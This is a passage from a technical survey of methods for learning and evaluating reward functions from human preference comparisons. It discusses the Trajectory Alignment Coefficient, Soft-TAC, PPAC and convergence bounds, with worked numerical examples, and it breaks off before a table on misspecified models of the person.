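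Both new rules again beat mutual information on log-likelihood and on the ρ-projection measure. This time the log-likelihood rule also beat the ρ-projection rule on the ρ-projection measure, except in the early queries. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the learner chooses questions greedily. Picking the question that looks best for the next step need not give the best result after many steps. They add that some measures may suit some domains better. The two measures are also closely related, since both compare Boltzmann probabilities. Building a rule around a measure thus gives it an advantage on that measure, but another rule may still score higher.

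### Judging a learner by its own objective

A rule's results are more convincing on measures it was not designed to optimize. When the log-likelihood rule beats mutual information on log-likelihood, this mostly confirms that the rule works as designed. When it also wins on EPIC distance, as it did with the feeding robot, the learned reward is probably better in a broader sense. The comparison would be fairer still if it included a measure close to what mutual information optimizes, such as cosine alignment or entropy. Wilde and colleagues did report such a measure, so they could show that their rule had the larger weight error in simple driving without performing worse as a result.

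Experimenters should therefore include at least one measure that none of the query-selection rules optimized, and score every learner on trajectories from the environment where the reward will be used. These trajectories should be separate from those used to choose questions, because overlap could inflate a rule's score.

One such advantage remains unexplained in Ellis and colleagues' three experiments. Their rules had access to trajectories from the target domain, but mutual information did not, so part of the improvement may come from that extra information rather than from the choice of f. Using the same domain for questions and scoring would separate the two effects. Comparisons with maximum regret and random questions would also help, since mutual information was the only baseline.

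*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) evaluates a rule that chooses comparisons for language models to judge. Its main measure is a form of policy regret, but it also reports accuracy and log-loss on held-out human answers. These extra scores are valuable because the regret is calculated against a reference reward fitted to earlier human feedback rather than against known true preferences.

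Most of the evidence for these rules comes from simulated users who follow the learner's own model or something close to it, and from reward functions with fewer than 20 parameters. Ellis and colleagues' method needs samples from a posterior, which are hard to obtain for a neural network with millions of parameters, and they leave that extension to future work. Active selection may also help less with networks that large. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares an active rule with random selection, at equal budgets, for training language models on preferences. It notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive under certain evaluators when the pretrained model is already strong.

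## Agreement in ranking trajectories: the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A person who can't state her weights can often still rank a few trajectories. A reward function also ranks them, by the total reward it gives each one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) to measure how closely the two rankings agree. Like accuracy on held-out answers, it doesn't require knowing the true reward.

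TAC is an application of a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b. The experimenter goes through every pair of trajectories the person has compared and counts four kinds:

- P, the concordant pairs, which the person and the reward function put in the same order
- Q, the discordant pairs, which they put in opposite orders
- X, the pairs tied only under the reward function
- Y, the pairs tied only for the person

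TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The score is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so a TAC of 0.84 means agreement on 92% of pairs. By the same formula, a noise ceiling of 90% on accuracy becomes 0.8 on TAC.

### Four routes, one reversal and one tie

Suppose the car passenger with true weights (1, −1, 2) can also drive through the city, a route with features (0.4, 0.3, 0.8). Her true rewards are 2.3 for the ring road, 2.0 for the village road and 1.7 for both the motorway and the city. The estimate (3.9, −1, 2) gives 4.62, 3.16, 4.60 and 2.86 in the same order. It reverses the village road and the motorway, separates the two routes she considers equal, and gets the other four pairs right:

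TAC = (4 − 1) / √(5 × 6) = 0.55

| Estimate | Cosine with w* | TAC | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −3, 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0 |
| (3.9, −1, 2) | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0 |
| (0.2, −1, 2) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| (4.1, −1, 2) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

The first estimate orders all five untied pairs correctly. It falls short of a perfect TAC only because it rates the motorway and the city 0.03 apart when they should be tied. The second and third estimates each reverse one pair and have the same TAC, but the third reverses the two best routes, so the car takes the village road and the passenger loses 0.3.

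TAC weights every pair equally, so it is insensitive to errors among the few best trajectories. A ranking of 100 trajectories has 4,950 pairs, so a reward function that swaps only the top two scores 0.9996. One that moves the worst trajectory to first place and leaves the rest in order gets 99 pairs wrong and still scores 0.96, even though a system that chose the highest-ranked trajectory would choose the worst one.

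### Changes that leave the score alone

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change its TAC. It also proves that, in tasks that go on forever, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change TAC, and neither does potential shaping if both trajectories in every pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. In tasks where runs end at different times, adding a constant favours longer or shorter runs and can reorder them.

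When people rank single trajectories, TAC also ignores the size of reward differences, unlike the ρ-projection measure. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Most people would agree with that order, so the TAC is 1. The paper adds a fourth option to the ranking, a way of driving that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above staying parked. A person would probably put it below, which lowers the TAC to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for the reward function to produce the person's ranking. Including such gambles in the ranking can therefore reveal a penalty of the wrong size, though they are harder to judge than two video clips.

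### Choosing between two reward functions

The paper used Hungry-Thirsty, a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another, to test whether TAC helps practitioners. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Eleven practitioners saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. The experimenters presented the ranking as a domain expert's but generated it from the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger. Each participant worked under three conditions:

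| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| With TAC and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements in choice were statistically significant (p = 0.01 and p = 0.006). Average time also fell from 11 minutes to about 6, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also excludes the time a real expert would need to rank the trajectories.

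The choices were easy to get right with a good measure. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward function produced policies that averaged 30 to 52 steps without hunger, while the other's policies averaged fewer than 2. The study is good evidence that TAC helps people avoid a useless reward function, but it hardly tests whether TAC can separate two decent ones. A real expert's ranking would also contain mistakes.

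### Which trajectories to rank, and how many

The 12 trajectories came from partly trained agents: four had low scores, four medium and four high. The set was deliberately varied because trajectories from one kind of behaviour can't reveal errors about other kinds. The best trajectory scored 90, while an optimal policy averages about 96, so the set contained no example of the very best behaviour.

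To find how many trajectories are enough, the paper scored 54 reward functions on trajectory sets of different sizes and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. It drew 50 sets of each size. Kendall's tau again measured the agreement, and the last column converts it into a share of pairs of reward functions, ignoring ties.

| Trajectories | Pairs to compare | Agreement with the 1,200-trajectory scores | Reward functions put in the same order |
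|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 | 91% |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 | 97% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.99 | over 99% |

With 12 trajectories, TAC would therefore put about one in eleven pairs of reward functions in the wrong order. The error rate would probably be higher among reward functions of similar quality, since these 54 varied widely.

The sampling error of a single score is also easy to estimate. If N pairs each use two fresh trajectories and there are no ties, the standard error is

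√((1 − TAC²) / N)

At a TAC of 0.8, the standard error is 0.15 for 15 pairs and 0.05 for 150. A full ranking of n trajectories produces many more pairs, but the pairs share trajectories, so one unusual trajectory affects n − 1 of them. The standard error can then be as large as √(2(1 − TAC²) / n). For 12 trajectories at the same TAC, that is 0.24, compared with 0.07 if all 66 pairs are treated as independent. The difference between two reward functions' scores is usually more reliable than either score when both are scored on the same trajectories, as in a paired test.

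Ranking more trajectories from the same source doesn't help if that source leaves out relevant behavior. If none of the trajectories contains a crash, for example, the score can't be used to check the crash penalty.

### Tuning eight weights by hand

Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had already picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips, and participants could review 15 of these pairs.

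After each change of weights, all participants saw the total reward that their weights gave each trajectory, and six of them also saw the TAC. Agents trained on the final reward functions from the TAC group landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, versus 20% for agents from the group without the TAC (one-sided p = 0.042). The TAC group also reported a lower workload (2.8 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale), though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group.

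The difference in landings is fragile. In the group without TAC, four of the five reward functions never produced a landing on the pad, and the fifth produced one in 99% of attempts. If one more reward function had done as well as the fifth, that group's average would have doubled.

The participants' final reward functions also provide a test of TAC. The three with the lowest scores, between 0.24 and 0.42, never produced a landing on the pad. Above that range, TAC predicted success poorly. Reward functions with scores of 0.62 and 0.64 succeeded almost every time, while one with 0.68 never did. Across all 11, the correlation between TAC and the success rate is 0.60, which is borderline significant for such a small sample.

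### Training a reward function to maximise agreement

Muslimani and colleagues then automated the tuning. Ordinary training methods can't maximise TAC directly, because the score stays constant until a pair changes order and then jumps. They therefore replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (R(A) − R(B)))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory A and −1 if she preferred B. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When there are no ties, Soft-TAC approaches TAC as α grows.

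The usual alternative is cross-entropy, the log-loss on the training answers. The two losses differ most on answers that the current reward function gets badly wrong. If the reward function scores the rejected trajectory 3 higher than the preferred one and α is 1, the gradient with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of 0.95 for cross-entropy but only 0.01 for Soft-TAC. Answers that clash strongly with the rest therefore have little effect on training with Soft-TAC. This is useful if the answers are mistakes, but harmful if they express real preferences that the learner has misjudged.

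Muslimani and colleagues prove that mistakes in the labels don't change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC when α is unlimited. The proof assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong and that some candidate reward function agrees with every correct label. Their experiments used an α of 1, so the proof doesn't directly cover them.

In Lunar Lander they trained ten sets of weights with each method:

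| Reward function | TAC | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander's default | 0.62 | 100% |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% on average |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.80 to 0.85 | 50% on average |

All 20 learned reward functions had a higher TAC than the default, yet on average they produced worse landings. Their TAC may be inflated, because it was probably computed on the same 148 pairs used to train them. The mismatch may also arise because the labels covered failed landings, where the researcher preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one, while the success rate ignores differences between failed landings.

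The third possible cause is that TAC doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward function. One participant's reward function gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It had a TAC of 0.73, but agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time, presumably because an untrained agent rarely lands and so rarely receives a reward. The formula also gives only a small penalty for ties, and this reward function ties all runs without a safe landing. A reward function that ordered every untied pair correctly could leave 47% of the pairs tied and still score 0.73.

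The difference between the two training methods in Lunar Lander could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The methods also did not differ significantly in two robot tasks with labels from six or seven people, although Soft-TAC's advantage in one of them was close to significant (p = 0.055).

The clearest differences came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. To teach fast driving, Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons based on lap times to learn the reward function's weight on progress along the track, and kept the rest of the function fixed.

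| Reward function | Weight on progress | TAC | Lap time (seconds) | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | Not reported | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | About 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 3.9 to 8.2 | 0.97 | 270.7 | 1.2 |

The two learned reward functions differ by only about 0.005 in TAC, or three or four pairs out of 1,429, but the drivers trained on them differ by seven seconds a lap. A wide range of weights on speed puts the recorded laps in nearly the same order. The size of the weight does affect how a newly trained driver behaves, because it determines how much speed counts relative to the other terms in the reward function.

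Soft-TAC also learned aggressive and timid driving styles from 118 comparisons. For the aggressive style, it raised the weight on overtaking from the default 0.5 to about 2.8 and nearly removed the collision penalty. Cars then collided 24 times per race on average, up from 9 under the default, but did not finish in better positions. For the timid style, it set the overtaking weight to zero and raised the collision penalty to at least 2.2, and collisions fell from 4.4 to 1.0.

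The timid reward functions had a TAC of about −0.27, meaning they disagreed with the preferences on more than 60% of pairs, yet they still produced the style the researchers wanted. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the learner could not make the overtaking weight negative. The fixed parts of the reward function also rewarded progress, so the bolder recorded runs may still have received more total reward.

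### Ranking policies instead of trajectories

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, object that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate a good reward function from a moderately good one. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), constructs a longer ranking from the same comparisons:

1. Learn from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is to an expert.
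2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve it in small steps by making the expert's better actions more likely, and keep K policies from along the way. If the values from step 1 are exact, each policy is provably better than the last.
4. Run all K policies from the start of each comparison, rank them by the reward they earn under the candidate reward function, and correlate that ranking with the known order.

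PPAC is the average of these correlations. Each correlation is given by Spearman's formula, 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where K is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's positions in the two rankings. With five policies, two rankings that differ only by a swap of two neighbouring policies have a correlation of 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on DoorKey, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They built five reward functions for each task, including two that added a bonus for an unrelated second goal. Every comparison paired an expert's trajectory with one from a half-trained agent. They used 5 trajectories from each for every DoorKey task and 50 from each for HalfCheetah.

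| Reward function | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

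PPAC separates the reward functions as intended, while TAC gives four of them a perfect score. The set-up made those perfect scores almost inevitable, because any reward function that favours the expert over the half-trained agent gets every pair right. TAC might also have separated the reward functions if the set had included trajectories from several stages of training, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends. The results therefore support using a finer ranking, but they do not show that Spearman's formula is better than Kendall's. PPAC also uses only the order of the policies, so it does not measure how much better one is than another.

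A constant reward probably scores −0.94 because DoorKey runs end at the goal. A slow agent collects reward for more steps than the expert does, so even a positive constant favours slowness.

PPAC also assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one optimal expert and all rejected ones from one worse policy. Ordinary comparisons don't fit this assumption. The car passenger prefers the village road to the motorway but the ring road to the village road, so the village road would be in both groups. Wang and colleagues add that a high score supports a reward function only in the situations the trajectories cover, and that poor estimates in step 1 make the ranking less reliable.

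### Rank agreement instead of policy performance

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) uses TAC as its main measure of a learned reward function. In its method, language models propose features. The method then invents trajectories, each written as a list of feature totals, and learns the feature weights from preferences between these trajectories. The test tasks are setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient and controlling traffic. In the insulin task, for one of two true reward functions, the method reached a TAC of 0.85 when a language model supplied the preferences from a realistic written brief. A reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same brief reached 0.27.

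The paper gives two reasons for not judging trained policies. First, training takes a lot of computation in these tasks, where one run can last 5,760 steps, and finding the best policy is intractable. Second, the paper argues that TAC checks how a reward function ranks all trajectories, whereas policy performance reflects only the ones that function ranks highest.

The first reason is sound, and TAC also separates the reward function's errors from the training algorithm's. The second is weaker because training pushes a policy toward the trajectories that the reward function ranks highest. The 500 test trajectories came from agents at different stages of training on the true reward. An agent trained on a flawed reward function may find behaviour that none of those agents tried, and TAC would not measure how highly the flawed function rates it. With 500 trajectories, the standard error at a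 TAC of 0.85 is at most 0.03, so the source of the trajectories is a greater concern than the sample size.

In the experiments with simulated preferences, the training labels came from a function fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories, which probably raised the method's scores. The insulin result above does not have this problem because a language model supplied the labels.

The paper also plots learning curves of TAC against the number of simulated preferences. Its method needed substantially fewer preferences than a neural network trained on real trajectories. One of the other models compared can score only whole trajectories, so it cannot be used to train an agent step by step, but TAC can still rate it because TAC needs only a ranking of the trajectories.

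The TAC curve can level off at 1 while the weights are still changing, because a finite set of trajectories doesn't uniquely determine them. A useful check is to train policies on a few of the learned reward functions, add their trajectories to the test set, and recalculate the whole curve. If TAC drops sharply, the reward functions were accurate only for the behaviour in the original set.

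## Guaranteed rates of convergence when the model of the person is right

A convergence theorem bounds a learner's error after a given number of answers. Unlike an experiment with particular simulated users, it covers every user who satisfies its assumptions. The results below mainly assume that people answer as the learner's model predicts, usually with Boltzmann errors and a reward that depends on the right features. Each theorem bounds one kind of error, which can be small while some of the reward weights are badly wrong.

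### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues' method picks each question to remove as much volume as possible. If the person never makes a mistake, this volume is the size of the region of weights that still fit her answers. The method is greedy, so a strategy that plans several questions together could do better.

Planning has a limited advantage because a question removes at least as much volume early on as it would later. If the best strategy uses k questions, each greedy question closes at least 1/k of the gap between the volume removed so far and the volume the best strategy would remove. After k × ln(1/ε) questions, the greedy method has therefore removed at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best strategy. For example, if the best strategy could remove 90% of the volume in 10 questions, the greedy method would remove at least 85.5% in 30 (ε = 0.05).

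Bıyık and Sadigh extend this guarantee to two of their batch methods, greedy selection and successive elimination. Both always include the single most informative question in the batch, so even if the other questions removed nothing, a learner with batches of ten would need at most ten times as many questions, or 300 in this example. The proof ignores errors from sampling and from the numerical search for questions.

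The remaining weights can differ widely even when their volume is small. Suppose the car passenger has true weights (1, −1, 2) on speed, drift and gap, and the car asks her only about pairs with the same gap. Ten questions that each halve the volume leave a wedge 0.35 degrees wide, like a very thin slice of an orange. The wedge has less than 0.1% of the original volume, but it contains both the direction of her true weights and the direction of (1, −1, −2), which describes somebody who wants the gap as small as possible. These directions are 109 degrees apart.

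A question about the gap would rule out one of them. But a question that halves the wedge's width again would remove just as much volume, so the volume rule ranks the two questions equally.

The guarantee is even weaker with Boltzmann errors, because volume is then the total of the unnormalized posterior, which every answer reduces, even an answer about two identical trajectories. An answer about identical trajectories halves every candidate's unnormalized probability, so ten of them remove 99.9% of the volume but leave the normalized posterior equal to the prior.

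### Maximum likelihood and the √(d/n) rate

A theorem about noisy comparisons can bound the error in the weights more directly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weight vector that gives the observed answers the highest probability. They fix β at 1, so the true weights have a definite length as well as a direction.

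Their measure of error depends on which questions the person answered. Let ψᵢ be the difference in features between the two trajectories in question i. The covariance matrix of these differences is

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ ψᵢψᵢᵀ

and the weighted error is

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ = √((ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*)) = √((1/n) Σᵢ ((ŵ − w*)·ψᵢ)²)

The last expression is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences the learner predicts for the questions the person has already answered. If those questions cover every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

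‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C is a fixed constant whose value the proof doesn't specify. If the comparisons don't cover some direction in feature space, the theorem adds a small amount λ to every eigenvalue of Σ and a corresponding term to the limit.

The constant γ describes how informative the most lopsided possible question is:

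γ = 1 / (2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB))

L is the greatest length of a feature vector, and B is the greatest permitted length of the weight vector. (The published lemma has LB in the exponents, but its proof uses 2LB, because the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either.) This γ equals p(1 − p), where p is the highest possible probability that the person answers a question correctly. When p is close to 1, her answer to such a question is almost certain in advance, so the learner gains little information from it.

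The proof has three steps:

1. The log-loss on the answers curves upwards around the true weights, by at least γ times the squared weighted error.
2. At the true weights, the slope of the log-loss comes only from the person's random errors. If the model of the person is right, these errors average out, leaving a slope of about √(d/n).
3. The estimate has the lowest log-loss, so it can't be further away than a slope of that size allows against that curvature.

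The second step of the proof needs the right model of the person. If her answers differ systematically from the model's predictions, the errors don't average out, no matter how many questions she answers.

Halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. At δ = 0.05, going from 4 features to 20 takes about 3.3 times as many. But an experimenter can't use the formula to work out how many comparisons are enough, because C is unknown and γ describes the worst case. For the passenger, L is about 1.19 and B must be at least 2.45, so γ is at most about 1/340. She had a 0.73 probability of answering her first query correctly, so p(1 − p) for that query is 0.20. A limit based on queries like that one would be about 66 times smaller.

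The theorem also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a version with an extra term that doesn't shrink as n grows, and leave open whether a better proof could remove it. The √(d/n) rate therefore doesn't carry over to a reward model whose whole neural network is trainable.

### Well-covered and poorly covered directions

Suppose the passenger cares only about speed and gap. The compared trajectories typically differ by 1 in speed but by only 0.1 in gap, and the two differences are uncorrelated. Σ then has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, and

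weighted error² = 1 × (error in speed weight)² + 0.01 × (error in gap weight)²

A weighted error of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.1 in the speed weight, or up to 1.0 in the gap weight. If her true weights are (0.8, 0.6), the estimate could be (0.8, −0.4), which has the wrong sign for the gap and a cosine similarity of 0.45 with her true weights.

With the same mix of questions, reducing the possible error in the gap weight to 0.1 takes about 100 times as many answers. Changing the mix can reduce the error with far fewer answers. If a tenth of the questions compare trajectories that differ by 1 in gap and not at all in speed, the eigenvalues become 0.90 and 0.109. For the same weighted error, the speed weight can then be off by at most 0.11 and the gap weight by at most 0.30.

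Zhu and colleagues suggest that a learner that can choose its questions should look for the pair with the highest √(ψᵀΣ⁻¹ψ). With the original eigenvalues, a difference of 1 in speed scores 1, while a difference of only 0.3 in gap scores 3. Like mutual information, this rule is meant to help the learner learn every direction.

If the choices the car faces resemble the questions, its typical error in reward differences is only 0.1. But suppose two routes are equally fast and one has a gap larger by 1. That route's reward is 0.6 higher for the passenger but 0.4 lower under the estimate (0.8, −0.4), so the car takes the wrong route.

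### A shrinking weighted error with a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the weighted error goes to zero but the learner's choices don't improve. There are four options, and the true weights on the two features that vary are (−1, 0.1):

| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The person compares option 2 with option 3 once, and option 1 with option 2 in the other n − 1 questions. Only the comparison of options 2 and 3 gives information about the first weight, and she gets it wrong 27% of the time. When she does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and the learner picks option 1 or 2, losing at least 1.0. Further comparisons of options 1 and 2 can't correct the error.

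The problem barely affects the weighted error, because the one question makes up only 1/n of the average. An error of 2 in the first weight contributes 0.63 with 10 comparisons but only 0.09 with 500. Zhu and colleagues simulated this case 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 500. The weighted error fell as the theorem predicts, but the chosen policy stayed poor.

They solve the problem with a pessimistic learner. It considers all the weights that lie within the error limit, finds each option's lowest reward under any of them, measured relative to a reference option, and picks the option for which this is highest. With option 3 as the reference, option 4 depends only on the well-known second weight, while options 1 and 2 could be very bad. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, it is at most a constant times

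weighted-error limit × √((φ_best − φ_ref)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_best − φ_ref))

where φ_best and φ_ref are the features of the best behaviour and the reference. The square root is about 1 here. The questions therefore need to cover the difference between the best behaviour and the reference, but not every weight.

### Three sources of error under partial observability

So far, the learner has known the features of every trajectory exactly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) drops this assumption. Suppose one feature is the time a car spends on ice, which its sensors can't detect directly. The car estimates the probability of ice from what it observes, using a learned model of its environment. If that model is wrong, the learner calculates the wrong features for the trajectories the passenger compared, even though its model of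 the passenger is right.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the weighted error is at most the sum of three terms. N is the number of comparisons, and ε is an upper limit on the average error in the learner's beliefs about the hidden state. They add ζ to every eigenvalue of Σ in their analysis.

| Term | Proportional to | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | √(d/N) | More comparisons |
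| Model mismatch | ε/√ζ | A better model of the environment |
| Regularisation | √ζ | A smaller ζ, which increases the mismatch term |

More comparisons reduce only the statistical term. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to the belief error ε, which makes the other two terms proportional to √ε, so halving them requires a fourfold reduction in ε. The statistical term becomes as small as the other two once N is on the order of 1/ε, multiplied by constants that depend on the task. After that, improving the model of the environment lowers the limit on the error more than adding comparisons does. The actual error may be much lower than this limit.

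Those constants can be very large, because the statistical term is divided by a quantity like γ that shrinks exponentially as trajectories get longer. If the reward per step is between -0.1 and 0.1, this divisor is about 1/150 for trajectories of 25 steps and 1/22,000 for trajectories of 50.

Zolnouri and Cayci also derive a bound on the error in the value that the learned weights assign to a fixed policy. The bound is uninformative because they convert weighted error to ordinary error by dividing by √ζ, and this division makes the regularisation term equal to the largest error possible for any weights of the permitted length.

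### Low regret without learning every reward

A learner can also have a guarantee on cumulative regret with much less knowledge of the reward. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly asks for a comparison between two options from a fixed list and updates its policy after each answer. Each option has its own reward, so these rewards replace the weights.

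They show that an earlier algorithm, VPO, can ask uninformative questions. Suppose one option has a reward of 1 and two others have 0. VPO draws both options in each comparison from its current policy. If the early rounds miss the good option, the policy favours the other two because their rewards relative to the good option's are so uncertain. VPO keeps comparing the two bad options, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.05 for moving away from the original policy, there is at least a 16% chance that VPO stays 0.5 or more below the best score for about 240 million rounds.

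Li and Yan's algorithm compares an option from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so its comparisons are about the reward differences that matter for improving the policy. With no penalty for moving away from the original policy, its cumulative regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per round falls roughly as 1/√T. This holds even if the learner never finds out exactly how bad the poor options are.

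Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, add feedback that is slightly wrong. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the same two trajectories. The total deviation of each source's answer probabilities from the ideal ones is at most ω. Their algorithm has a cumulative regret of about

√(K/M) + ω

apart from constants and logarithms. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the first term is 50. If every source is off by 0.005 per round, ω is also 50. Increasing the number of sources to 100 cuts the first term to 10 but leaves the second at 50. Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the ω term in the worst case.

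### Reading a rate from a log-log plot

An experimenter with simulated users can check whether a learner achieves a claimed rate. If the error is c/nʳ, then

log(error) = log c − r log n

so a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line with slope −r. A weight error that falls as 1/√n has a slope of −1/2. Other measures should then have different slopes, because some are roughly proportional to the square of a small weight error:

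| Measure | Expected slope |
|---|---|
| Length of the weight error, or angle from the true weights | −1/2 |
| Mean squared weight error | −1 |
| 1 − cosine alignment | −1 |
| Gap between held-out log-likelihood and the noise ceiling | −1 |
| Average regret, if true weights vary smoothly across users | −1 |

A slope of −1 for one minus the cosine is therefore no faster than a slope of −1/2 for the angle. Two learners with parallel lines have the same rate but different constants. In Zhu and colleagues' work on rankings, for example, a learner can model a ranking of several options as a whole or split it into pairs, and both estimates converge at the same rate. Modelling the whole ranking gave a smaller error in their simulations, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than of four. If two lines both have a slope of −1/2 and one has half the error of the other, the better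 learner needs a quarter as many answers to reach the same error.

The plot has to cover a wide range of n. Between 10 and 100 queries, slopes of −0.5 and −0.4 lead to final errors that differ by only 26%, which variation between users can easily hide. The first few points also depend heavily on the prior. A slope steeper than −0.5 doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the error and assumes users who make Boltzmann errors. With error-free users, well-chosen questions can reduce the error much faster.

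If the line flattens, part of the error isn't shrinking. Suppose two learners both have a random error of 2/√n, but one also has a constant bias of 0.1. The root-mean-square errors are:

| Comparisons | Unbiased learner | Biased learner | Biased learner's slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.224 | – |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.141 | −0.33 |
| 1,600 | 0.050 | 0.112 | −0.17 |
| 6,400 | 0.025 | 0.103 | −0.06 |

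The experimenter can estimate the bias long before the line is flat by plotting the squared error against 1/n. The biased learner's squared error is 0.05 at 100 comparisons and 0.02 at 400. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.01 at 1/n = 0, so the estimated bias is √0.01 = 0.1.

A flat tail can also come from poor coverage, so it helps to plot the weighted error as well. If the weighted error keeps falling at the expected rate while the ordinary error levels off, the learner needs questions about the neglected directions. If both level off, more questions probably won't help, and the experimenter should look for a source of bias, such as too few posterior samples, wrongly calculated features or a wrong model of the person.

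## Converging on the wrong weights when the model of the person is wrong

If somebody doesn't answer as the convergence theorems assume, the learner can still become certain, but about weights that aren't hers.

This follows from Bayes' rule. For two candidate weight vectors, let g be the difference between the average log probabilities they give to her answers. After n answers, the learner multiplies its initial odds between the two by exp(n × g). The exponent grows with n, so almost all the probability ends up near the candidate with the highest average, even if its predictions are poor. That candidate is w* if the model of the person is right, but usually some other vector if the model is wrong.

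### A passenger who plays safe

Suppose a second car passenger has true weights of 2 on speed and 1 on the gap to other cars. The car repeatedly offers her a choice between two rides. A third of the pairs differ by one unit in speed, a third by one unit in gap, and a third by one unit in both, with the faster ride having the smaller gap. When only one feature differs, her choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. When both differ, she finds the choice hard and always takes the ride with the wider gap, although the faster ride is worth 1 more to her.

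The learner applies the Boltzmann model to all three kinds of question. Its best fit is (0.84, 2.35), which makes the gap nearly three times as important as speed, when to her it is half as important. The cosine similarity between the fitted weights and her true weights is 0.72.

| Question | Her answers | Best fit predicts | True weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap, different speed | Faster, 88% | 70% | 88% |
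| Same speed, different gap | Wider gap, 73% | 91% | 73% |
| Faster ride has the smaller gap | Faster, 0% | 18% | 73% |

Her answers have an average log probability of −0.46 under the best fit and −0.75, worse than a coin toss, under her true weights. Thirty typical answers are therefore more than 6,000 times as probable under the best fit as under her true weights.

The next table gives large-sample approximations. Posterior spread is the typical distance between a posterior sample and the estimate, and weight error is the typical distance between the estimate and w*. The last column is for a passenger with the same true weights who follows the Boltzmann model on every question.

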